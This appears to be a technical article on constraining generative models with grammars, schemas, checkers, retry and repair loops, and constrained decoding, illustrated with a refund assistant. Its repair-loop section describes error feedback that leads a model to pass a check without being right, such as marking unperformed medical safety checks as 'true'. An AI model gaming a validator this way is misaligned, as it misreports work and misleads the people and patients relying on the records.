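# Constraining the outputs of generative models with formal specifications and invariant checks

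## Random outputs and fixed specifications

Constraining a generative model with a formal specification means pairing a system that produces random output with a fixed rule that a program can apply to that output. The models are mostly language models, which write text, computer code and commands to other software one token (usually a few characters) at a time. The rules come from older parts of computer science and include grammars, which define the legal strings of a format; types, which restrict the values a piece of code may handle; invariants, conditions that must hold throughout a process; and access policies, which list who may do what.

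Pairing a generative model with a formal specification is most useful where no person reads the output before it takes effect. An odd sentence from a chatbot wastes a moment of the reader's time, but an equally small error by an agent, a language model that calls tools in a loop and acts on the results, can trigger an unintended payment. Engineers also write instructions into the prompt, measure error rates on test cases, or hire people to attack the system (red-teaming). Those methods lower or estimate the chance of a bad output, whereas a formal rule can exclude the output altogether, within limits that depend on what the rule covers and where a program applies it.

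### The output distribution

A language model has a fixed vocabulary, commonly tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for each token. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the sum to give probabilities. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a toy example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, each naming an action. Scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking a question and 0.019 for denying the request. The decoder, the part of the software that picks tokens, draws one at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then scores the whole vocabulary again, and the process repeats until the decoder draws a special token that ends the output.

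The probability of a whole output is the product of these steps. For a prompt p and an output s made of tokens t₁ to tₙ,

μ(s) = P(t₁ | p) × P(t₂ | p, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | p, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If every token of a 100-token answer has probability 0.99, the whole answer has probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so nearly two runs in three produce a different answer. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of 20 tokens over a vocabulary of 50,000.

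An exponential is never zero, so plain sampling gives every one of those sequences a nonzero probability. Developers often lower the temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax. In the toy case, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the order lookup to 0.869 and cuts that of the denial to 0.001, while a temperature of 2 raises the denial to 0.079. Other common settings give zero probability to all but the highest-ranked tokens, but a forbidden token can rank first and be kept.

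One different token early in an output changes the text that every later step conditions on. In an agent, it can also change which tool runs, what the tool returns and what the agent does next. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks, five times each under identical settings. Depending on the configuration, 18 to 46% of the tasks did not get the same result (pass, partial or fail) in all five runs. For a customer, this variation can mean that a request approved on Monday is denied on Tuesday, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists lost trust among the consequences.

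### An assistant that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop lets an assistant built on a language model issue refunds. A customer who paid €40 for an order writes in to complain. The shop wants whatever the assistant does to meet four conditions.

| Rule | Requirement | What a checker has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The output is a record with an order, an amount and a currency | The output |
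| Data | The amount is at most what the customer paid | The output and the payment record |
| History | All refunds on the order add up to at most what the customer paid | The output, the payment record and every earlier refund |
| Intention | The customer deserves the refund | No fixed list |

Two refunds of €25 each satisfy the data rule but together break the history rule. If refunds are always positive, the history rule implies the data rule, but the two are still worth separating because the data rule needs one lookup and the history rule needs a reliable ledger. The intention is different because it depends on a fact about the world, whether the parcel really arrived broken. If a shop tries to turn that into a rule such as "refund if the customer attaches a photo", it writes a different requirement from the one it had in mind.

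Written policies for real systems mix these kinds. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of automated judges for agents, gives its retail refund agent eight instructions. One is to refund exactly the amount that an eligibility check authorised, which a program can test by subtraction. Another is to assert only what the agent's observations support, which a reader has to judge.

### Specifications and checkers

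Formally, a specification is the set of allowed outputs. A checker is a program that tests whether an output is in that set and always returns the same verdict for the same input. A language model used to judge outputs therefore doesn't qualify unless its answers are made repeatable, and even then its verdicts may not match the set. A checker's input includes any data it reads, so a €25 refund can pass in the morning and fail in the afternoon without inconsistency if another refund was issued at noon.

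A checker is sound if it blocks everything the specification forbids, and complete if it lets through everything the specification allows. For the data rule, suppose the €40 included €5 postage. A checker that compares refunds with the price of the goods alone is sound, because it blocks any refund above €40. It is incomplete, because it also blocks a permitted refund of €38. A checker that uses the pre-discount list price of €50 is complete but unsound, because it lets through a refund of €45.

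A program can be sound simply by rejecting everything, or complete simply by accepting everything. For the format rule, a short program can be both. For some specifications, such as the set of computer programs that eventually stop, no program can be sound, complete and certain to finish, so the designer has to choose which kind of error to tolerate.

Soundness and completeness also take the specification as given. A checker can be sound and complete for the photo rule while the shop pays out on doctored photos. Someone still has to decide what a precise specification should require. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* argues that proofs of software shift this burden onto whoever writes the specification, and for a messy application, writing the specification can be harder than writing the program.

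### Rules that fail early and rules that fail at the end

Some violations can be detected before the output is complete. The distinction between these and other violations goes back to *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977), which divides what one might prove about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Its example of safety is a buffer with room for b messages, where the number of messages n must always satisfy 0 ≤ n ≤ b. Lamport calls such a condition invariant if it is always true during execution, and proves it by showing that it holds at the start and that no single step can break it. The history rule has the same form, with the total refunded in place of n and the amount paid in place of b.

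Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally defined safety and liveness properties in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (an execution that stops repeats its final state forever) and a property P as a set of executions. P is a safety property if every execution outside P has some finite beginning that no continuation can extend into an execution in P, so the violation happens at an identifiable point. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that extends it into an execution in P, so it is never too late to satisfy P. They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

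In generated text, tokens take the place of states. Suppose the assistant is writing the amount on the €40 order, digit by digit. The output can still be correct after "4" but not after "41", because further digits only make the number larger or add cents, so a checker can stop there. This assumes that the format rule excludes scientific notation, since many formats allow "41e-1", which equals 4.1. A record with no currency, however, is only unfinished while the assistant is still writing, and becomes wrong when the assistant ends its output.

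Strictly speaking, the missing currency still violates a safety property, since nothing can follow the end of an output, but the violation shows only when the output ends. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem with arithmetic expressions, which a program can compare with the right answer only once they are complete. It accepts each partial expression that could still turn out right, then tests the result when a marker of completion appears. This lets machinery built for rules that can be checked early handle a rule that can be checked only at the end, though it no longer saves work by stopping early.

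A shop can satisfy all its safety rules by doing nothing. An assistant that never pays anybody, for example, follows both the data rule and the history rule. The shop therefore also needs a liveness property, such as "a customer who is owed a refund eventually receives it". No finite record of events can violate this property, because the money might still arrive later. In practice, developers add a deadline such as "within 14 days", which turns the rule into a safety property whose violation a program can detect on day 15.

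### Two meanings of a bound

When engineers speak of bounding a model's output, they may mean that forbidden outputs have probability zero. In the toy case above, software could delete the denial token and rescale the probabilities of the other three to 0.649, 0.206 and 0.145, so that a denial cannot occur. Constrained decoding does this at each token during generation. A checker on finished outputs also stops denials from leaving the system, although the model still generates them.

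The other meaning is to leave the model unchanged and bound the probability P that an output satisfies the specification. P is the sum of μ(s) over all complete outputs s in the allowed set. A proof that 1 − P is at most 0.02 bounds the failure rate but does not prevent failures. At a denial rate of 0.019, ten thousand such requests produce about 190 denials, and the bound still holds. Because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length, nobody can compute the sum directly, so Suresh and colleagues compute an interval that must contain P. They call such an interval sound, a use of the word related to its use for checkers.

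The two kinds of bound also differ in which prompts they cover. P applies to a single prompt, so a customer who phrases the complaint differently faces a different P. A sound checker in front of the payment system holds for every prompt, including those written to defeat it. But it does not measure how often the model would have failed without it, which someone choosing between two models would want to know. Suresh and colleagues accordingly describe their method as complementary to constrained decoding.

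### The same output every time

People also confuse both of these with determinism, which means that the model returns the same output whenever it receives the same input. They usually try to achieve this by setting the temperature to zero, so that the decoder takes the highest-scoring token at each step (greedy decoding). In theory, this removes the randomness.

Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the highest-scoring token, the same prompt often produces different texts. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large Qwen3 model produced 80 different texts when asked a thousand times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The differences came from the serving software,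 which processes many customers' requests together in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can slightly change a token's score. When two tokens nearly tie, that can change which one the model picks. With routines that add in the same order for any batch size, all thousand texts were identical. These routines are slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test on a smaller model.

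Later work confirms the effect and shows that it is harder to fix than it looked. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt to a small Qwen3 model produced different text from token 58 onwards when it ran in a batch of eight instead of alone, while batches of 32 and 128 made no difference. A single prompt shows that this can happen, but not how often. In *Vosti* (2026), Qin, Du and colleagues tested the "deterministic" modes that two widely used inference engines now ship. On the model Gemma3-4B, all four configurations gave mismatched scores in every category of test. Mismatched scores need not change the text, but they mean that identical text is no longer guaranteed. Their own engine, which comes with machine-checked proofs, gave matching scores in every comparison. Anthropic has instead withdrawn control over temperature. According to its *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7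 and later models reject any non-default temperature, and a setting of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models.

Even a perfect repair would not restrict which outputs the model can produce. Qin and colleagues define determinism as a condition on pairs of runs: the same prompt and the same starting state of the sampler must give the same scores and tokens, for as long as both runs continue. Any output is acceptable if the other run matches it, and they note that their definition does not require correct results. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) states that "a repeatable but wrong model remains wrong". An assistant that refunds €500 on the €40 order every time is fully deterministic. The shop should prefer one that never refunds more than €40, even if it words its reply differently for each customer and is therefore not deterministic.

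Hydari and Iqbal recommend repeatability for regression tests and for replaying incidents. But getting a proper record from one run of the refund assistant at temperature zero does not show that customers will get proper records, because a request that differs by even a comma is a new input.

### Where a check can sit

A checker can run at three points, which differ mainly in what it can read. During generation, it has only the partial output and any data loaded beforehand, and it works by removing candidates for the next token. The format rule suits this point, and so does the data rule if the amount paid was loaded. Once the output is finished, a checker can judge the whole record, and the software can discard a bad one and request another. Just before an action takes effect, a runtime monitor, which is a program between the model and the payment system, can consult the shop's live records.

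The history rule belongs in that last position, but timing still matters there. Two copies of the assistant handling the same order at once could each read a refunded total of zero, approve €25, and together pay out €50. To rule out this kind of interference, Lamport's proofs for programs that run side by side must show that each process keeps its own conditions true and that no step of another process can make them false. For refunds, the system must check the total and record the new payment in one indivisible operation.

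Two recent systems enforce a rule about where money can go before issuing a refund. Refunds must go to the original payment method or a gift card, so that a fraudster cannot divert the money. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a customer demands a refund to a PayPal account and threatens to complain. The system, AGENT-C, makes the rule a precondition of the refund command, and the agent refuses and passes the case to a human. In *LedgerAgent* (2026), the model proposes a refund to a credit card for an order the customer paid for with a gift card. The system checks whether the proposed destination appears in the order's payment history, without using a language model, and blocks the command. The customer then accepts a refund to the gift card, and it goes through.

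## Checking finished outputs and retrying failures

The simplest way to enforce a specification is to let the model finish, run a checker on the result, and ask again if the output fails. This needs no access to the model's internals, so it works with any model available through an API. The total time depends on how long each check takes and how often the model fails. The main weakness is that some wrong outputs pass the check.

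### The cost of checking one output

Specification languages differ in what they can express, and the more expressive ones generally cost more to check.

| Language | Example rule | Cost of checking one output |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expression | An order number is two capital letters and six digits | Proportional to the output's length |
| Context-free grammar | Every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket | Proportional to length for most practical formats, more for arbitrary grammars |
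| JSON Schema | The record has an order, a positive amount and a currency from a list | Polynomial, except with one rarely used feature |
| Predicate over data | The amount is at most what the customer paid | Whatever the predicate costs to run, here one lookup |

A regular expression describes a pattern of characters, such as `[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{6}` for the order-number rule. Software can turn the expression into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states. The automaton changes state according to each character it reads and accepts the string if it ends in a state marked as accepting. This check takes one step per character. Many programming languages instead use backtracking, which can be exponentially slow on some patterns. Even a strong model can fail to follow a simple pattern. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, required identifiers of 3 to 31 characters that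 start with a lower-case letter. Asked to turn a street address into an identifier, a GPT-5.6 model wrote `888_7th_avenue`, which starts with a digit.

An automaton with a fixed number of states cannot keep track of brackets nested to any depth. A context-free grammar can describe them because its rules may refer to themselves. For example, a list contains values, and a value may be another list. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual check. A lexer groups the characters into symbols such as numbers and keywords, and a parser reads the symbols while keeping a stack of everything still open. If the grammar allows the parser only one move at each point, the work is again proportional to the length. Designers of data formats and programming languages usually aim for such grammars.

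Arbitrary grammars take longer to check, though not enough to matter for a refund record of 200 characters. Abboud and Backurs (2015), in *If the Current Clique Algorithms are Optimal, so is Valiant's Parser*, explain that the fastest known method, from 1975, takes about as long as multiplying two n × n matrices, where n is the length of the string, while practical methods take roughly n³ steps. They also proved that a faster parser would bring a breakthrough on a well-studied graph problem, which suggests that one will be hard to find. In 2026 OpenAI lowered the theoretical bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication from about 2.37 to 2.25, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit algorithm for the new bound.

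JSON is a text format that stores data as named fields and lists, and JSON Schema is the standard language for specifying which fields a record may have and what they may contain. *Validation of Modern JSON Schema* (Attouche, Baazizi and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how hard it is to check a record against a schema. For older versions of the language, the problem is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved in polynomial time. The 2020-12 version added general dynamic references, which make the problem PSPACE-complete, as hard as any problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such problems.

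An ordinary reference always points to the same definition, while the meaning of a dynamic reference depends on the schema where the check started. In an example from Attouche and colleagues, a schema for trees gives each node data and a list of children. A second schema reuses it but forbids extra fields, and the dynamic reference applies that stricter rule to the children as well. Checking time can grow sharply only when the schema itself can grow. It stays polynomial for any fixed schema, or any fixed limit on the number of dynamic references. A team that writes its own schema is therefore unlikely to have a problem, but a service that accepts schemas from unknown users should set a time limit.

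Dynamic references are very rare in practice. Viotti (2025), in *Blaze*, found 10 in more than 31,000 schemas from GitHub. Bugs and slow validators are more likely problems. Viotti also found that several popular validators return wrong verdicts in some cases, and Attouche and colleagues found many that take exponential time even on schemas without dynamic references. A schema can also accept data its author didn't expect. The tree schema accepts a record whose fields are misspelled as "daat" and "hcilreden", because JSON Schema ignores unknown fields and treats every field as optional unless the author specifies otherwise. A refund with "amount" misspelled as "amuont" would pass for the same reason.

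JSON Schema can cap a refund at a fixed number, but it cannot compare the refund with what this customer paid. For that, programmers write a predicate, a function that reads the output and any other data it needs and returns true or false. One of Verma's checks compares the item count stated in a model's output with the number of items listed. A predicate can be any program, so it may run slowly or never finish. Treating a timeout as a failure keeps the checker sound, though it may reject some good outputs. More restricted rule languages, such as Datalog and temporal logic, keep the running time predictable. They come up again in the discussion of agents.

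A rule can also be a logical formula that a string of bits must satisfy. For example, a customer returns some of three items, A, B and C, and the assistant writes 1 for each item it refunds and 0 for the others. The shop's conditions are "A or B", "if A, then C" and "not both B and C". The string 101 passes, and 110 fails the second condition. Even with thousands of bits and conditions, the checker only has to read the formula once and fill in the values. It is much harder to find a string that passes, or to tell whether a half-written one can still be completed.

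### One output and all inputs

All these checks look at one finished output. If that output is a program, the shop may want to know how it will behave in every future run. Suppose the model writes a function that calculates refunds and must never return more than the customer paid. Checking a single run means comparing two numbers, but no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible function, whether all its runs will follow this rule.

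To see why, take any program M and build a refund function that first runs M and then returns the amount paid plus one euro. This function breaks the rule if and only if M eventually stops. An algorithm that could determine whether any given refund function breaks the rule could therefore also determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

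Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of what programs compute. Unless all programs have the property or none do, no algorithm can decide it for every program. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as whether it follows the grammar of its language. Tools can still prove the rule for many functions and give up on the rest, and the shop can always compare each refund with the payment when the function returns it.

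### What retrying achieves

Let p be the probability that one output passes the checker, and suppose the tries are independent. Then k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The expected number of tries until one passes, E, satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, because the first try always happens and the process starts over with probability 1 − p. Solving gives E = 1/p. At p = 0.9, the shop needs 1.11 tries on average, and three tries in a row fail one time in a thousand.

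Statisticians call this procedure rejection sampling. It has a useful property: it removes the forbidden outputs and otherwise leaves the model's preferences alone. The loop returns an allowed output s, which has probability μ(s) on any single try, if the first try gives s, or the first fails and the second gives s, and so on:

μ(s) + (1 − p)μ(s) + (1 − p)²μ(s) + … = μ(s)/p.

Retrying until an output passes the check makes every allowed output more likely by the same factor. If a €20 refund and a €25 refund are both allowed and the model proposes the first twice as often, it will also be twice as common among accepted outputs. This remains true if the software stops after a fixed number of tries, as long as only accepted outputs are counted.

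But p can be tiny. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, for test scripts for the SQLite database in a format defined by a grammar. Only 2 of 500 samples passed. At that rate, a valid script takes 250 tries on average, and a run of 500 tries produces none 13% of the time. For the bit strings, if a model picks 40 bits at random and only one string satisfies the formula, it needs about a trillion tries on average.

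Retrying also needs randomness, so at temperature zero a second try usually fails in the same way as the first.

### Requests that never pass

The formula (1 − p)^k applies to a single request. Engineers usually measure p as an average over many requests, and using that average in the formula can give a badly wrong answer.

The average pass rate can overstate how much retrying helps, because some requests may be more likely to pass than others. Suppose 90% of all outputs pass. If every request has a 90% chance of passing on each try, three tries leave 0.1% of requests without a valid output. If instead nine requests in ten always pass and one in ten never does, 10% of requests have no valid output however many times they are retried. In general, if p is a request's chance of passing on each try, the share of requests that still fail after k tries is the average of (1 − p)^k over all requests,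 which is never smaller than the value computed from the average p.

The same thing happens even when no request is impossible. If pass rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the average is 50%, and the share of requests still unsolved after k tries is 1/(k + 1). Ten tries then leave 9% unsolved, about ninety times the 0.1% expected if every request had a 50% pass rate. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real data. The failure rate on each maths problem fell exponentially with the number of tries, but the average over problems fell much more slowly because a small fraction of problems with very low success rates dominated it.

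In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older small model, has an average solve rate of 27% on 128 competition problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. An engineer can spot such uneven solve rates by running each test request ten times and looking at each request's pass rate.

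### Outputs that are valid but wrong

Suppose the shop collects 100 outputs and has an employee judge each one. The checker accepts 90 of them, but 4 of those 90 are wrong. One, for example, refunds €4 to a customer who deserved €40. The checker accepts it because the format is right and the amount is below what the customer paid. So 4/90, or 4.4%, of accepted outputs are wrong.

More tries do not lower that share. Iyengar derives that if an output is accepted with probability s, and is both accepted and correct with probability a, then N tries end in a correct output with probability (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N). As N grows, this approaches a/s, which is 95.6% here because a is 0.86 and s is 0.90.

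| Tries allowed | Correct refunds | Wrong refunds | No valid output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 94.6% | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 95.5% | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| No limit | 95.6% | 4.4% | 0% |

This assumes that all requests are alike. If they differ, retrying can make things worse. Suppose 80 of the 100 requests are easy and always get a correct refund. On each of the other 20, an output is correct 30% of the time, wrong but valid 20% of the time, and invalid 50% of the time. With a single try, 90 outputs pass and 4 of them are wrong, as before. With unlimited retries, all 20 hard requests eventually pass, but 40% of those are wrong, so the shop pays 8 wrong refunds instead of 4. If a wrong refund costs four times what a correct one is worth, the shop does better to stop after one try.

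*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on programming tasks. It used a short set of tests as the checker and a much longer set to find which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the short tests but failed the long ones. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of tries was often below ten, and for weak models it could be zero. The models are from 2024, so the exact numbers are out of date, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any model whose accepted outputs include wrong ones.

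Valid but wrong outputs also occur in simple office tasks. In *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), a small model turned 200 requests into calendar entries. When only the prompt described the format, every entry was valid, but 8.5% were wrong, mostly in the length or topic of the meeting. When the software enforced the format during generation, one request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes. Because these wrong entries were all valid, none would have triggered a retry loop.

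Lowering the 4.4% takes a better checker. If the shop adds a rule that catches three of the four wrong refunds and no correct ones, 87 outputs pass and 1.1% are wrong. But some errors leave nothing for a rule to test. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, lists "plausible but wrong" as a failure that nobody can detect from the reply alone. It recommends checking against a source, a second reader or a person. Using another language model as the second reader helps less than one might hope, because models tend to miss the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges.

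### Returning the error message to the model

When an output fails, the software can add it and the checker's error message to the prompt and try again, which engineers call a repair loop. The tries are then no longer independent, and the accepted outputs no longer follow the model's original distribution. But a good error message can help the model produce a passing output when repeating the same prompt keeps failing.

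Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, tested a repair loop on three small open models that wrote structured records for 320 invented medical cases. The prompt already contained the schema and two examples, and 89.0% of records passed at the first try. One repair raised this to 97.0% and a second to 99.0%, while a third fixed nothing more. Most errors were in notation, such as "BD" for a drug taken twice a day where the schema requires "BID". The models ran at temperature zero, so asking again without the error message would have produced much the same text, and the message probably caused the improvement.

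Ten records never passed. In one, the dose was in mg/kg/hour, a real unit that is missing from the schema's list. The specification was too narrow, so the model could pass only by writing something else.

Larger commercial models show a similar pattern. Verma ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models through a three-step task, with up to three repairs per step. Of the first attempts, 75.7% passed, and 948 of 973 runs eventually finished. Almost all the unfinished runs came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which at first wrapped every answer in formatting marks that the parser could not read. It dropped the marks after the error message, but in 24 steps one field was also too long and stayed too long on every attempt. The early error messages mentioned only the formatting, so in 23 of those steps the model received only one error message about the length before it ran out of attempts. Verma suggests removing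 the marks first and then reporting any other errors, but did not test whether that helps.

The content of the error message matters a great deal. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had two small models plan moves in 50 text adventure games, with four calls per game. In one game, the plan was to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the command to open the chest failed because it was already open. When told only that the command was not allowed, the better model won 14 games. It won 18 when the message also gave the position of the error and the rejected command, and 36 when the message added a list of allowed commands. The results were almost the same whether this information came as ordinary sentences or as labelled fields.

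A fuller error message helped more than extra tries. On a subset of 15 games, the better model won 4 with the bare error message, whether it had four calls or eight. With the full message, it won 11 with four calls and 12 with eight.

A helpful error message can also lead the model to satisfy the checker without getting the answer right. If the message gives €40 as the maximum refund, the assistant can pass by writing €40, whatever the customer is owed. A more worrying example is Shen's schema, which requires two fields to be true, one confirming that the patient's allergies were checked and one confirming that drug interactions were. If the model writes "false", the loop returns an error and prompts the model to correct it, even if nobody has done the check. Shen did not measure whether the records were medically correct, so the rise to 99.0% shows only that more of them fit the schema.

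### When no output passes

A system needs a limit on the number of tries and a plan for what to do when it reaches that limit. The programs that Handschuh and colleagues describe stop after a fixed number of tries, or earlier if the same error message comes back twice. The results above support a low limit, since Shen's third repair gained nothing and Verma's overlong fields stayed overlong.

It also helps to record why the process stopped, because a rejected output, no response from the model and no response from the payment service each need different handling. If the payment service timed out, the refund may already have gone through, and trying again could pay the customer twice. The software should not silently fix an output by guessing what the model meant, and Handschuh and colleagues rule out even changing "ja" to "yes".

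For refunds, the safe default is to hold the money and pass the case to an employee. Handschuh and colleagues describe a similar approach for bank transfers, in which rules and a language model each produce a decision to release, hold or block a payment, and the system applies the strictest one. If the model fails to answer or its output is unreadable, the system treats that as a hold. This is easy to get wrong. In two systems from a programming contest, an AI judge that could not be reached counted as a yes, and an unreadable reply counted as a clean result. Holding by default suits cases where a delay does little harm, but not an emergency line, where holding back a call can be harmful.

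Staff also have to handle the cases on hold, and a refund that waits too long misses the shop's 14-day deadline. With 10,000 requests a day and an average pass rate of 90%, three tries leave about ten cases a day for staff if every request is equally likely to pass, but a thousand if one in ten can never pass.

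## Restricting each token during generation

Retrying wastes most of the model's work when valid outputs are rare, as in the SQLite test. Software that can read and change the model's token scores can instead use constrained decoding. At each step, it removes every token that would make an allowed output impossible, so the model never finishes an invalid script. The hard part is finding those tokens fast enough to keep up with the model, and for some rules nobody knows a fast method.

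### The masking algorithm

A viable prefix is a partial output that can still become an allowed one. If an order number is two capital letters and six digits, "AB12" is a viable prefix and "A1" is not. Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, outline the loop that most constrained decoders share:

1. The model reads the text so far and computes a score for every token.
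2. A checker marks each token that would leave a viable prefix. It marks the end token only if the text is already an allowed output.
3. The software sets the scores of all unmarked tokens to minus infinity. Softmax then gives them probability zero and rescales the rest to add up to one.
4. The decoder draws a token. If it is the end token, the output is finished. Otherwise the decoder appends it and the loop starts again.

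The marks for the whole vocabulary form a mask. For the support agent with four possible tokens, a rule against denials produces a mask that blocks only the denial token.

Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, give a short proof that the loop works. The loop can draw the end token only when the text is already allowed, so every finished output is allowed. It also never gets stuck, provided that the vocabulary includes every single character as a token. Each token it draws leaves a viable prefix, which has at least one completion, so the loop can always draw either the end token or the first token of that completion.

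All this assumes a perfect checker. *ChopChop* (2025), a framework for enforcing rules about the meaning of code, calls a prefix checker sound if it accepts only viable prefixes and complete if it accepts every viable prefix. An unsound checker can let the model reach a dead end, where every next token is wrong. An incomplete checker makes some allowed outputs unreachable without raising an error. Even with a perfect checker, masking changes the relative probabilities of the allowed outputs, whereas retrying until an output passes preserves them.

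### Finite and pushdown automata

A finite automaton for the order-number rule needs nine states, one for each number of characters read so far, from zero to eight. After "AB12" it is in state 4. The token "3" would take it to state 5 and "3456" to state 8, so the checker allows both. It excludes "C" and "34567" because the automaton has no path for them. The end token is allowed only in state 8. With so few states, software can check the whole vocabulary against each state in advance and store nine masks, then look up the mask for the current state during generation.

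The stored masks are correct only if the automaton has no dead states, which are states with no path to an accepting state. Software can find dead states by following transitions backwards from the accepting states. Any state it does not reach is dead, and the software can delete it. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) states that once the dead states are gone, every prefix the decoder writes can be extended to an allowed string.

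Nested formats need a pushdown automaton, which also has a stack, a pile of symbols that it can change only at the top. It adds a symbol for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. If a closing bracket appears when the stack has no matching symbol to remove, the text is invalid. Brackets can nest to any depth, so there are infinitely many possible stacks, and software cannot store a separate mask for each.

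### Tokens and grammar symbols

A parser reads the symbols that the lexer has assembled, but a language model generates tokens, whose boundaries often don't match those of the symbols. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2027), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, give examples from JSON, where one token may contain a whole symbol (`true`), part of one (`tru`) or several (`}]`).

A decoder that allows only tokens matching exactly one grammar symbol can make a model less accurate. The model cannot use a token that joins a space and a quotation mark, for example, so it has to spell the same text with smaller tokens it would rarely choose. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues tested this on school maths problems with answers in JSON. Such a decoder lowered the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, from 41.5% to 30.8%. With a decoder that let tokens span several symbols, accuracy was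 41.8%.

Bhat and colleagues show how to handle the mismatch with a small grammar for sums:

```
E ::= A | A + E
A ::= N | ( E )
```

A number N is one or more digits. An expression E is a value A, optionally followed by a plus sign and another expression. A value is a number or an expression in brackets. The vocabulary has nine tokens: `1`, `2`, `12`, `+`, `(`, `)`, a space, `1+` and `)+`.

Suppose the model has written "1". Another digit might follow, so the lexer has not yet passed a number to the parser, and the parser's stack is empty. The token `+` would end the number and give the parser a number and a plus sign. The text could continue to "1+2", so the checker allows it. The token `)` would also end the number, but the stack has no opening bracket to match it. No later text can fix that, so the checker blocks it. If the model has written "(1" instead, the stack holds an opening bracket,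 which `)` removes. The checker allows `)` because "(1)" is a complete expression.

| Next token | After "1" | After "(1" |
|---|---|---|
| `1`, `2` or `12` | Allowed | Allowed |
| `+` | Allowed | Allowed |
| `1+` | Allowed | Allowed |
| `(` | Blocked | Blocked |
| `)` | Blocked | Allowed |
| `)+` | Blocked | Allowed |
| End of output | Allowed | Blocked |

The token `1+` does two jobs here. It extends the number from 1 to 11 and then adds a plus sign.

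### Tables that make masking fast

The obvious way to build a mask is to try every token with the lexer and parser at every step. This is slow because current vocabularies have 128,000 tokens or more. In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) measured 3 to 15 seconds per token for Outlines, a library that worked this way on programming-language grammars.

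GreatGramma does most of its computation before generation starts. It builds a table that lists, for each lexer state and token, the sequence of grammar symbols that the token would complete, followed by one symbol that could come next. In the middle of a number (N), `+` gives the sequence "N +" and `)` gives "N )", while `1`, `2` and `12` all give just "N". Many tokens share a sequence, so the parser has far fewer cases to consider. A reversed copy of the table maps each sequence back to its tokens.

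The tool then sorts the sequences for each parser state into those the parser can always read, those it can never read, and those it can read only with certain stacks. At the start of an expression, for example, it can always read "N +", can never read "N N" because a value cannot directly follow a value, and can read "N )" only with certain stacks. If the parser can read a sequence with an empty stack, it can read it with any stack, since it never touches the symbols underneath. The sequences it can never read are those it fails to read even when it ignores the stack. Only the remaining sequences need testing during generation.

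GreatGramma took between 25 seconds and a little over four minutes to do this preparation for grammars of Go, Java and Python, and then 5 to 32 milliseconds to compute each mask. An earlier tool, SynCode, needed 9 to 54 minutes to prepare. Such preparation times are acceptable for a programming language, which rarely changes, but not for a grammar that changes with every request.

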